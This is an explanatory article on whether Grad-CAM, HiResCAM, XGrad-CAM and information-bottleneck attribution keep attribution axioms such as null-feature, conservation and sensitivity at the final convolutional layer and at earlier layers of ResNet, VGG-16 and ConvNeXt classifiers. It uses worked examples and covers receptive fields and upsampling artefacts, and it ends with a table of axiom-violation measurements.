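# Do Grad-CAM and information-bottleneck explanations keep their axioms below the final convolutional layer?

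## Heat maps, target layers and the axioms they are held to

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one number for each category it has learned, such as "tiger cat" or "fire engine". Feature attribution methods try to explain one of these numbers by scoring how much each region of the picture contributed to it. Users view the scores as a heat map on top of the image. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most popular of these methods for convolutional networks, the type of network that dominated image classification in the 2010s. Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) is a later method that draws on information theory.

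Grad-CAM and information-bottleneck methods both compute their heat map at a layer inside the network, which the user picks. Late layers give coarse maps and early layers give sharp ones, so users are tempted to pick earlier layers. However, a sharper map is not necessarily correct. Researchers often judge correctness by axioms, which are properties that any sound attribution should have, such as giving no credit to something that has no effect.

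### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the output of the layer before it, and each filter produces a grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern occurs at each position. Each grid is called a channel, or feature map. A position in the grid is a cell, and the number in it is an activation. A function called ReLU usually then replaces negative activations with zero. At a few points the filters move in steps of two cells instead of one, which halves the width and height of the grid, and the number of channels typically grows to compensate.

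The standard example is the ResNet, a family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). In a ResNet each short block of layers computes a correction, which the network adds to the block's input. The blocks form four stages, and each stage has its own grid size. For the 50-layer version and a picture 224 pixels wide and high, the architecture tables in *Towards Image Understanding from Deep Compression without Decoding* (2018) and *Biologically inspired deep residual networks for computer vision applications* (2022) give these dimensions:

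| Stage | Usual label | Grid of cells | Image pixels per cell | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | conv2_x | 56 × 56 | 4 × 4 | 256 |
| 2 | conv3_x | 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 | 512 |
| 3 | conv4_x | 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | 1,024 |
| 4 | conv5_x | 7 × 7 | 32 × 32 | 2,048 |

The labels can be confusing because conv3_x is stage 2. After stage 4, global average pooling replaces each of the 2,048 channels with its average over the 49 cells. A single linear layer turns those averages into 1,000 class scores, one for each category in ImageNet, the photo collection on which researchers usually train these networks. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. In attribution papers, "the final layer" means the last convolutional layer, here the end of stage 4, which is the last point before pooling removes the grid needed to draw a map.

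### Cutting the network in two

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defined attribution for a function $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a baseline $x'$ that represents the absence of input, such as a black image. An attribution is a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$, relative to the baseline. They were interested in the network's own inputs, but the mathematics works for any numerical inputs to any function.

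This is why heat maps at inner layers make sense at all. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, write the whole network as

$$f_{\text{full}} = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the part of the network up to and including a chosen layer, the target layer, and is treated as preprocessing. The rest of the network, $f_{\text{explain}}$, is the head. The attribution method explains the head, whose input is the activations at the target layer.

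One can cut a ResNet after any stage, but the choice greatly affects how hard the explanation problem is. With the cut after stage 4, the head of a ResNet-50 consists of average pooling and one linear layer. Rao and colleagues point out that a method applied there explains only a fraction of the network, which is much easier than explaining all of it. With the cut after stage 1, the head also contains the thirteen blocks of stages 2 to 4, each with three convolutions.

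### How Grad-CAM computes a map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the activations $A^k_{ij}$ at the target layer, where $k$ is the channel and $(i,j)$ the cell, and from the score $y^c$ of the class $c$ that the user wants to explain. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients during training, supplies $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$. This is the rate at which the class score would change if that one activation rose slightly. Grad-CAM then averages the gradients of each channel over all $Z$ cells, which leaves a single weight per channel:

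$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Next it adds up the channels, each multiplied by its weight, and applies a ReLU:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} \Big).$$

The result is a grid with the same height and width as the target layer. Bilinear interpolation then upsamples the grid to the size of the image by blending the values of neighbouring cells. At stage 4 of a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM reduces 100,352 gradients to 2,048 weights, uses them to compute 49 map values, and interpolates those values over 50,176 pixels.

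Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because they wanted only evidence in favour of the class and expected negative values to belong to other objects in the picture. Removing it raised the top-1 error from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent in their ImageNet localisation test, where the task is to draw a box around the object. Averaging the gradients gives a channel the same weight at every cell, even if the head uses that channel in only one corner of the grid. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead gives gradient times activation, the basis of a variant named HiResCAM.

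*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced IBA, which mixes noise into the target layer and searches for the mixture that lets the least information through while the network still predicts the class. The resulting heat map shows how many bits must pass through each cell.

### What the axioms require

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or artefacts of altering the image. An axiom avoids this problem because one can check it on a function so simple that the right answer is obvious. In the examples that follow, $f$ is the function being explained, $a_i$ is the attribution to feature $i$, and the baseline is zero.

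The null-feature axiom, or dummy axiom, comes from cooperative game theory. Feature $i$ is null if $f(S \cup \{i\}) = f(S)$ for every set $S$ of the other features, where absent features take their baseline values. The axiom requires a null feature to receive an attribution of $a_i = 0$. If $f = 3x_1$, then $x_2$ is null, so $a_2 = 0$. The definition covers every set $S$ because redundancy can hide a contribution. With $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ and both features at 1, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, but neither is null because each raises the output from 0 to 1 when the other is absent.

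*Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022), the study behind the dispute over early layers, uses this version of the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues use a weaker one, Sensitivity(b), which requires zero attribution only if the function does not depend on the variable at all. The two differ for $f = x(1-x)$ at $x = 1$. Removing $x$ by setting it to 0 leaves the output at 0, so $x$ is null under the stricter axiom and must get zero attribution. Sensitivity(b) does not require this, because $f$ depends on $x$. Gradient times activation gives $x$ an attribution of $-1$, which violates the stricter axiom. It still satisfies Sensitivity(b) for every function, because a variable that the function ignores has zero gradient.

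Class sensitivity is more a desirable property than a classical axiom. If two classes depend on different features, their explanations should differ. For example, if the cat score is $x_1$ and the dog score is $x_2$, a method that returns the same map for both fails. Identical maps are acceptable when both classes depend on the same feature, and on ordinary photographs nobody can rule this out. Khakzar and colleagues say this is why they test the property on artificial features.

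Conservation, or completeness, specifies what the attributions must add up to. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) requires them to add up to the class score, $\sum_i a_i = f(x)$. Sundararajan and colleagues require them to add up to the difference from the baseline, $f(x) - f(x')$. If $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4$, both features are 1 and the baseline is zero, attributions of 2 and 3 satisfy the baseline version, whose total is 5, but not the class-score version, whose total is 9. The missing 4 is a bias, a constant that depends on neither feature. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) uses the class probability as the total instead. For Grad-CAM, the axiom applies only before the ReLU, which discards negative contributions, so Fu and colleagues state it for the plain weighted sum of channels.

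Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same output on every input. A network that computes $2x$ and one that computes $x + x$ should get the same explanation. Fu and colleagues note that Grad-CAM and its relatives break this axiom because their maps depend on the layer. For example, a layer added just before global average pooling could shift every channel three cells to the right and wrap the overflow round to the left. Averaging ignores order, so all class scores stay the same for every image, but a Grad-CAM map at the new layer moves three cells to the right. Grad-CAM does satisfy the axiom if the activations at the target layer are taken as given and only the internals of the head vary, because it uses only gradients from the head, and equal functions have equal gradients.

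The word "sensitivity" names two different requirements. Sensitivity(a), as defined by Sundararajan and colleagues, requires that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. Their example is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0 and any method that multiplies by it gives $x$ zero attribution. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) uses "sensitivity" in this sense when it criticizes Grad-CAM for violating it.

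Fu and colleagues ask for an exact amount. In their axiom, which one can call ablation sensitivity to keep the two apart, the attribution to a feature must equal the drop in output when that feature goes to zero. For a Grad-CAM map the feature is a whole channel, and the condition reads

$$f(A) - f(A \text{ without channel } k) = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_k A^k_{ij}.$$

In the flat example, the attribution would have to be exactly 1. Ablation sensitivity can contradict conservation. Let $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with both features at 1. Removing either feature leaves the output at 1, so ablation sensitivity requires both attributions to be 0, while conservation requires them to total 1. No method can satisfy both axioms for all functions, which is presumably why Fu and colleagues aimed only to meet them "as much as possible".

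### Cells are not pixels

None of these definitions specifies what counts as a feature, and papers define it differently. Ablation sensitivity applies to channels. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) states the dummy axiom for cells, the spatial positions in a deep layer. Khakzar and colleagues define a feature as a patch of pixels in the image. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) calls an axiom about redundant input features ill-posed for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM with different channel weights, because the method returns a spatial heat map.

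The choice matters because an axiom can hold for the cells of the target layer and fail for the pixels of the image. Grad-CAM and IBA compute values for cells, and upsampling assigns those values to pixels by position alone, so the top-left cell of a 7 × 7 grid colours the top-left corner of the image. The formula does not guarantee that the activation in that cell came from that corner.

A cell can depend only on its receptive field, which Araujo, Norris and Sim define in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) as the region of the input that produces the feature. Their accompanying software library lists a receptive field 483 pixels wide for the last layer of a ResNet-50, with neighbouring cells 32 pixels apart. That is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, and with the padding the library lists, each of the 49 cells can in principle respond to every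 pixel. In practice the influence is much more local. Luo, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) that it follows a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical region. A cell's position is therefore a decent but inexact guide to where its activation came from.

Upsampling can give pixels scores that are too high or too low. Suppose a cat's ear fills the left half of a 32 × 32 block and empty sky fills the right half. The cell's high score is correct, but upsampling also applies it to the sky, which may be null. Conversely, a cell may be null while the pixels beneath it affect the class score through neighbouring cells.

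For *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built a network in which the second kind of pixel can be counted. They modified VGG-16, an older convolutional network, to give its last convolutional layer a 14 × 14 grid, and fixed at zero all weights leading from the bottom nine rows of cells to the rest of the network. After training on ImageNet, it still put the right class among its top five guesses for 87.0 per cent of test images, compared with 90.4 per cent for an unmasked version. The cells in the nine rows are null by construction, but most of the pixels under them are not, because the convolutions carry information upwards into the five connected rows. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, 24 per cent of the image, have no route to the output.

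HiResCAM gave the nine rows of cells exactly zero, as the null-feature axiom requires. After upsampling, its map was blank over 61 per cent of the image, including 82 rows of pixels that can influence the score. Grad-CAM did worse, giving positive values even to the 54 rows of pixels that cannot influence it. Proofs about a method's formula generally cover cells, while experiments that plant something in the image test pixels, so a good result in one does not imply a good result in the other.

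### Why users move to earlier layers

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the "best compromise between high-level semantics and detailed spatial information". They wrote that Grad-CAM can visualise any activation in a deep network, and when they tried shallower layers of two older networks, localisation got progressively worse. However, when they used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the method missed some bicycles, which they suspected was because a 14 × 14 map was too coarse for such thin objects. A ResNet's final grid is coarser still, with a quarter as many cells.

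Moving the target layer from stage 4 to stage 1 increases the heat map from 49 cells to 3,136. IBA uses an earlier layer by default. Schulz and colleagues place the bottleneck after conv3_x in a ResNet-50, the 28 × 28 grid of stage 2, because interpolation from a later layer would blur the map. Cells in earlier layers also have smaller receptive fields, so they correspond more closely to the pixels under them. But each stage moved into the head makes it larger, and a method that correctly explains an average and a linear layer may not correctly explain dozens of convolutions.

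Khakzar and colleagues ran IBA and Grad-CAM++ at all four stages of a ResNet and reported that the maps gave more weight to features with no effect on the output at stages closer to the image. They concluded that the axioms hold only at the final layer. It remains unclear whether depth itself or the way particular methods handle it causes this, and whether the conclusion applies to cells, pixels or both.

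## What holds at the final layer, and for which networks

It is easy to prove that Grad-CAM satisfies the axioms at the final convolutional layer of a ResNet, because everything after stage 4 is an average and a weighted sum. However, the proof applies to the cells of the map before the last ReLU, and users look at a rescaled and enlarged version of that map. The proof also fails for several well-known networks.

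### Why several methods give the same map

Let $m_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$ be the mean of channel $k$ after global average pooling, $w^c_k$ the linear layer's weight for that mean, and $b^c$ its bias. The class score is:

$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k\, m_k + b^c = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij} + b^c, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The second form comes from swapping the sum over channels with the sum over cells. It splits the class score into one number per cell plus a constant. The gradient is then

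$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z},$$

which is the same at every position $(i,j)$ of a channel.

Fu and colleagues use this to compare four methods that take a weighted sum of the channels: Grad-CAM, its predecessor class activation mapping (CAM), Ablation-CAM, and their own XGrad-CAM. CAM works only on networks of this kind. Ablation-CAM sets each channel to zero in turn and measures the effect.

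| Method | Weight of channel $k$ | Value after pooling and a linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | Weight in the linear layer | $w^c_k$ |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient over the cells | $w^c_k / Z$ |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in class score without the channel, divided by the channel's total activation | $w^c_k m_k / (Z m_k) = w^c_k / Z$ |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, with each cell weighted by its activation | $w^c_k / Z$ |

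CAM's weights are larger by the constant factor $Z$, which disappears when software rescales the map for display. The equality also means that Ablation-CAM's extra computation has no benefit here. On VGG-16, where its maps do differ from Grad-CAM's, Fu and colleagues measured 0.735 seconds per image for Ablation-CAM and 0.021 for Grad-CAM.

HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, also gives the same map, because averaging identical gradients doesn't change them. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) tested both methods on ImageNet photographs. The overlap with the object's bounding box was identical at all three thresholds. In a test that removed the highest-scoring pixels, the results differed only when half of the pixels were gone (2.2562 against 2.2563).

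### Checking the axioms on the cells

Removing a cell means setting its activations to zero in every channel. This lowers the class score by $a_{ij}$, regardless of which other cells are present. A cell is therefore null exactly when $a_{ij} = 0$, so the null-feature axiom holds.

The values $a_{ij}$ sum to $y^c - b^c$, where $b^c$ is the head's output for a grid of zeros. Conservation therefore holds exactly if the axiom uses a zero baseline, but if it requires the full class score, the sum differs by $b^c$. Fu and colleagues measured this bias term on 1,000 images at the last spatial layer of five networks, including ResNet-101 and Inception-v3, and found it small on average.

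Ablation sensitivity also holds, because setting channel $k$ to zero lowers the score by $w^c_k m_k$, which equals the channel's total in the map. The conflict between ablation sensitivity and conservation does not arise when the score is a plain sum over channels.

In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) connects this result to game theory. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in output when the feature joins a randomly chosen set of the others. It is the only rule that satisfies the null-feature axiom, conservation relative to the empty set, and the symmetry and linearity axioms. Cai approximates the head with a linear function and shows that HiResCAM then returns the Shapley value of each cell. When the head is pooling followed by one linear layer, the approximation is exact and Grad-CAM returns the same values.

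A small example makes this concrete. Take two channels on a 2 × 2 grid, with weights $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$ and a bias of 2:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both channels have a mean of 2, so the score is $2 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 2 + 2 = 4$. The gradient is 0.5 at every cell of channel 1 and −0.25 at every cell of channel 2. Before the ReLU, the map is

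$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The map's values sum to 2, the score minus the bias. Removing the top-left cell lowers the score from 4 to 1, and removing the bottom-left cell raises it from 4 to 5. These changes match the map's values. The top-right cell is active in both channels, but its contributions of 1 and −1 cancel, so it is null and correctly gets zero.

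### Which networks qualify

The proof requires both the pooling and the single linear layer, which ResNets and Inception-v3 have. The target layer must also be the one that feeds the pooling. In a ResNet, this is the output of the last block, after the residual addition and ReLU. The last convolution inside that block does not qualify because part of the signal bypasses it through the skip connection.

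VGG-16 does not qualify because it passes its last grid to dense layers with a separate weight for each position. Gradients therefore vary across the cells of a channel, and the methods in the table give different results. Zhang and Günther point out that face-recognition networks often flatten their last grid in the same way.

Other networks apply a nonlinear function after pooling. The gradient is still the same at every cell of a channel, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM still agree, but conservation can fail. Suppose the score is $m^2$, the square of one channel's mean. The gradient at each cell is $2m/Z$, and the map totals $2m^2$, twice the score.

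ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, is a more extreme case because it ends in global average pooling yet fails conservation completely. After pooling, it standardises the channel means by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread before applying the linear layer. Doubling every activation at the target layer therefore leaves the class score practically unchanged. When scaling a function's inputs does not change its output, the products of gradient and activation sum to zero. Before the ReLU, ConvNeXt's Grad-CAM map therefore sums to approximately zero for every image and class, however high the score.

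### What the last ReLU removes

In the 2 × 2 example, Grad-CAM's final ReLU changes the −1 to 0, leaving 3 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere. The map now sums to 3, which equals neither the score (4) nor the score minus the bias (2).

The null-feature axiom holds, because the two null cells still get zero. But the bottom-left cell, which counts against the class, now gets zero too, so Sensitivity(a) fails. If only that cell were active, the score would be 1 instead of the baseline's 2, but the map would be blank.

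The ReLU can also remove differences between classes. For example, a second class with weights 2 and −2 has a map with 3 and −1 in the top row and −2 and 0 in the bottom row before the ReLU. The top-right cell counts against this class but not the first, and the bottom-left cell counts against it twice as strongly as against the first. After the ReLU, both classes have the same map.

Negative evidence may matter in practice. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with perturbation methods, which alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. Removing pixels based on the perturbation maps could increase the classifier's accuracy, while removing them based on Grad-CAM's maps did not. The paper suggests that the negative values in the perturbation maps may be the reason. This is plausible, since deleting evidence against the right class should help, but the methods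 also differ in other ways.

Whether the null-feature axiom holds also depends on where the ReLU is applied. The variant Grad-CAM Elementwise applies a ReLU to each product of gradient and activation before adding up the channels. In the example, the top-right cell then keeps its contribution of 1 and loses the −1 that cancelled it, so a null cell gets positive heat. LayerCAM, which removes negative gradients instead, also gives that cell 1. Both methods break the axiom at the final layer of a network for which Grad-CAM satisfies it.

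Cai argues that such methods confuse locating objects with explaining decisions. Zhang and Günther's results fit this. Grad-CAM Elementwise overlapped with the bounding boxes slightly better than Grad-CAM, at 40.15 against 38.76 per cent with the lowest threshold. However, removing the pixels that Grad-CAM Elementwise ranked highest hurt the classifier less, with scores of 0.2518 against 0.2665 for the top tenth (higher is better).

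### Does CAM itself break the axioms?

*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* argues that CAM violates implementation invariance, sensitivity and completeness even in networks with global average pooling. The argument is about the map after it has been rescaled for display. The unscaled CAM value of a cell is $f_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$. Max normalisation sets negative values to zero and divides by the largest value. Min-max normalisation subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range.

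The counterexample adds a constant $C$ to $f_{ij}$ at every cell and for every class. All class scores rise by $C$. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so every probability stays the same, but the map can change. In the 2 × 2 example, with the cells in reading order, $f$ is 12, 0, −4, 0. Adding $C = 4$ gives:

| Normalisation | Map with $C = 0$ | Map with $C = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
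| Max | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 |
| Min-max | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 |

With max normalisation, the map highlights two null cells although the probabilities have not changed. Min-max normalisation gives the same map for any $C$, but it always assigns 0.25 to the null cells and zero to the cell with the strongest evidence against the class.

Whether the counterexample applies depends on where the constant $C$ enters the network. In an ordinary ResNet, the natural place for it is the bias of the last layer. Changing this bias affects neither the activations nor the gradients, so the Grad-CAM map stays the same. The map changes only if $C$ is part of each cell's value. This can happen in the networks that *Keep CALM* uses, which apply the linear layer to each cell before pooling.

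A modified version does work for an ordinary ResNet. Adding 1 to the weight of channel 2 for every class raises all scores by $m_2$, so the probabilities are again identical for every image. The weights in the example change from 2 and −1 to 2 and 0, and the map before the ReLU changes from 3, 0, −1, 0 to 3, 1, 0, 0. The top-right cell is therefore null in the original network but not in the modified one. Min-max normalisation cannot remove this difference, because the shift varies from cell to cell.

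Whether this violates implementation invariance depends on what the map is supposed to explain. The two networks have different class scores, so each map correctly explains its own network's score. But the probability is the same in both networks, so the two maps cannot both be the explanation of it. A user who wants to know why the network prefers one class to another can subtract one class's map from the other's before any ReLU or rescaling, which cancels every shift the classes share.

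The sensitivity charge is right about displayed maps, as the ReLU example shows. It does not apply to the plain weighted sum.

*Keep CALM* proposes a network that avoids these problems by design. One branch estimates how likely each cell is to contain the decisive cue, and another estimates the class probabilities given that cell. A cell's attribution is the product of the two, and these attributions add up to the predicted probability. In a test on bird photographs, where the correct regions were the body parts that distinguish two species, the best version scored 34.3 per cent average precision, compared with 29.6 for CAM. Its ImageNet accuracy was 70.4 per cent, compared with 74.5 for the ordinary network.

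But this design also hides negative evidence. Suppose two cells are equally likely to contain the cue, and one certainly shows a cat while the other certainly shows a dog. The cat probability is 0.5, and the dog cell gets zero attribution for "cat". Removing the dog cell would move all the weight to the cat cell and raise the cat probability to 1. Conservation therefore holds even though a cell with zero attribution has a large effect.

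### How much of the image a cell responds to

All of these results concern cells in the final layer's grid, not pixels in the image. Cai's proof and upsampling both treat the grid as a smaller copy of the image with the same layout. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the upsampled map can, in the worst case, miss the pixel responsible for the prediction.

One can calculate a cell's receptive field layer by layer. Let $r$ be its width and $j$ the distance between neighbouring cells, both in pixels and both starting at 1. A layer with filters $k$ cells wide that move in steps of $s$ cells changes them to

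$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (k-1)\,j, \qquad j_{\text{new}} = s\,j.$$

A filter three cells wide adds only 2 pixels at the start of the network but 64 pixels in stage 4 of a ResNet-50, where cells are 32 pixels apart. The last convolution of VGG-16 has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, with cells 16 pixels apart. For the original ResNet-50 the formula gives:

| Stage | Pixels per cell | Width of receptive field in pixels |
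|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 35 |
| 2 | 8 | 99 |
| 3 | 16 | 291 |
| 4 | 32 | 483 |

The version in PyTorch's standard library applies its stride of 2 slightly later in each stage, and its final receptive field is 427 pixels wide. In both versions, the receptive field is already wider than a 224-pixel image by stage 3.

The bell curve that Luo and colleagues found arises because many paths through the network connect a pixel near the centre of this area to the cell, while very few connect a pixel at the edge.

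If all filter weights were equal, the bell curve would have a standard deviation of about 26 pixels for VGG-16 and 57 for ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 figure would fall to about 41 if half of the signal skipped each block. The pixels directly beneath a cell would account for only 5 to 10 per cent of the total influence on it. Trained filters are far from uniform, so real cells may be more or less local than this.

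### Measurements in trained networks

Zhang and Günther traced individual cells of a 7 × 7 grid back to the image. For each cell, they adjusted the image in small steps to push that cell's activations towards zero, and recorded which pixels changed most. On a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet-101 depended on a small part such as an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. On a face, cells in the shallowest of three networks mostly matched the region beneath them, but top-row cells in the two deeper networks responded to the centre of the face. These few examples show that a cell can respond to areas outside the region beneath it, but not how often this happens.

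Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured the problem across a whole test set. They studied ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares the cells of its last grid with learned examples of object parts. It shows users the best match as a box on the image, using the same kind of upsampling as Grad-CAM. The researchers altered only the pixels outside the box, to weaken the match as much as possible. If cells depended only on the pixels beneath them, these changes would have almost no effect on it.

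With a ResNet-34, the strength of the match fell by 23.7 per cent on average and classification accuracy fell from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent. With VGG-16, the match weakened by only 7.0 per cent, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to that network's narrower receptive field. The alterations were adversarial, so these figures show the effect outside pixels can have, rather than their usual effect in an ordinary photograph.

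Training, as well as architecture, affects the result. Sacha and colleagues retrained the ResNet-34 version with parts of the images masked and a penalty for matches that changed when the rest of the image was removed. The fall in match strength shrank from 23.7 to 1.7 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 76 per cent. Theoretical receptive field size therefore does not determine how well cells line up with pixels.

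A network could avoid the overlap by moving each filter by its full width at every step, so that no two cells share pixels. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025), on agents that learn to act from images, describes this option but adds that it makes the network learn less well.

### Heat from interpolation alone

Even if every cell depended only on its own patch, upsampling would still misplace some of the heat. Suppose one cell away from the border of a 7 × 7 map has the value 1 and all others are null. After bilinear interpolation, the heat is 1 at the centre of that cell's 32 × 32 square and falls linearly to 0 at the centres of the adjacent squares. Pixels just inside an adjacent square can therefore get about half the maximum heat, even though they belong to a null patch.

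The important cell's heat, averaged over its own square, is $0.75^2 \approx 0.56$ of the cell's value. The other 44 per cent of the total heat is in the eight surrounding squares, which are all null. Drawing the cells as plain squares would avoid this error but would not address receptive fields.

The share of misplaced heat is the same at every stage, but heat spills 16 pixels into the neighbouring patches at stage 4 and only 2 pixels at stage 1. Receptive fields are also widest at stage 4, so cells correspond least closely to pixels at the final layer, even though the proof for cells is strongest there.

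*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) reports that interpolation adds artefacts to Grad-CAM-style maps from the final layer, while maps from shallow layers are noisy and less specific to the class. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li et al., 2021) reports a similar trade-off for IBA, whose estimate of information is most accurate at the deepest layer.

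## Averaging gradients over space: how Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ break the axioms

At the final layer of a ResNet, averaging a channel's gradients changes nothing, because they are all equal. At most other layers, the gradient varies from cell to cell, so averaging gives credit to cells that have no effect. Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients, which causes errors even at the final layer of a ResNet.

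### The class score at any layer

The proof for the final layer splits the class score into one number per cell plus a constant. Fu and colleagues proved that a similar split exists at every layer of a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs and pooling:

$$y^c = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij} + \varepsilon.$$

The double sum adds up gradient times activation, and $\varepsilon$ is a bias term. The equation holds because, for a given image, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. With the on/off pattern fixed, the rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. Each unit therefore equals its own bias plus the sum of the previous layer's units, each multiplied by its gradient.

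Fu and colleagues start from the class score and substitute this expression layer by layer until they reach the target layer. Every layer on the way leaves its biases behind:

$$\varepsilon = \sum_{t} \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial u^t_j}\, b^t_j,$$

where $t$ runs over the layers after the target layer, $u^t_j$ is unit $j$ of layer $t$, and $b^t_j$ is its bias. ResNets also contain batch normalisation, but in a trained network this only multiplies and shifts each channel by fixed amounts, and the shift counts as a bias. At the final layer of a ResNet, $\varepsilon$ is just the bias $b^c$ of the linear layer.

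### What the average leaves out

Take one channel with $Z$ cells, and let $g_i$ be the gradient and $A_i$ the activation at cell $i$, with means $\bar g$ and $\bar A$. The channel's share of the class score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{Z} g_i A_i = Z\,\big(\bar g\,\bar A + \mathrm{cov}(g, A)\big), \qquad \mathrm{cov}(g,A) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{Z} (g_i - \bar g)(A_i - \bar A).$$

The covariance between gradient and activation is positive when the channel is most active at the cells where the class score depends on it most. Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by $\bar g$, so its total for the channel is $Z\,\bar g\,\bar A$, which omits the covariance. The omitted term is zero if the gradient is the same at every cell.

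A channel with two cells is enough to show the effect. Suppose the head uses only cell 1, so that $f = A_1$, and the activations are 3 and 1:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 1 | |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | |
| True contribution | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| XGrad-CAM | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

The covariance here is 0.5, and twice that is 1, the amount missing from Grad-CAM's total. Grad-CAM breaks three axioms. Cell 2 is null but gets positive heat, the map sums to 2 instead of 3, and removing the channel lowers the score by 3 while the map assigns it only 2.

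XGrad-CAM is the repair that Fu and colleagues proposed. They wrote the violations of conservation and ablation sensitivity as a single quantity and looked for the channel weights that make it as small as possible. Ignoring two terms that they found to be small, the solution is an average in which each cell's gradient counts in proportion to its activation:

$$\frac{\sum_i A_i\, g_i}{\sum_i A_i} = \frac{3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0}{3 + 1} = 0.75.$$

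With this weight, a channel's total in the map always equals its sum of gradient times activation, which includes the covariance that Grad-CAM drops. But XGrad-CAM still spreads that total over the channel in proportion to activation. The null cell, cell 2, therefore gets a quarter of the heat, as it does with Grad-CAM, and the two maps are identical after rescaling for display. Only a weight of zero would give cell 2 no heat, and that would make cell 1 blank as well.

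Averaging can also give a channel zero weight. If $f = A_1 - A_2$ with the same activations, the score is 2 and the contributions are 3 and −1, but the gradients 1 and −1 average to zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank.

These errors can occur even with a shallow head. The function $f = A_1$ is a single linear layer with weights 1 and 0, and it can directly follow the final convolutional layer. The errors come from gradients that vary over space, and a deeper head matters only because it makes such variation more likely. HiResCAM, which doesn't average the gradients, gives the correct values, 3 and 0.

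### Errors at the final layer of VGG-16

VGG-16 has this kind of head, since its dense layers use a separate weight for every position. Fu and colleagues measured how far four methods violate the two axioms at the network's last spatial layer, using the ImageNet validation images and the class the network ranked first. They expressed the conservation error as a fraction of the class score and averaged the ablation-sensitivity error over all channels.

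| Method | Conservation error | Ablation-sensitivity error |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.303 | 0.030 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.145 | 0 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.051 | 0.008 |
| Grad-CAM++ | far above 1 | far above 1 |

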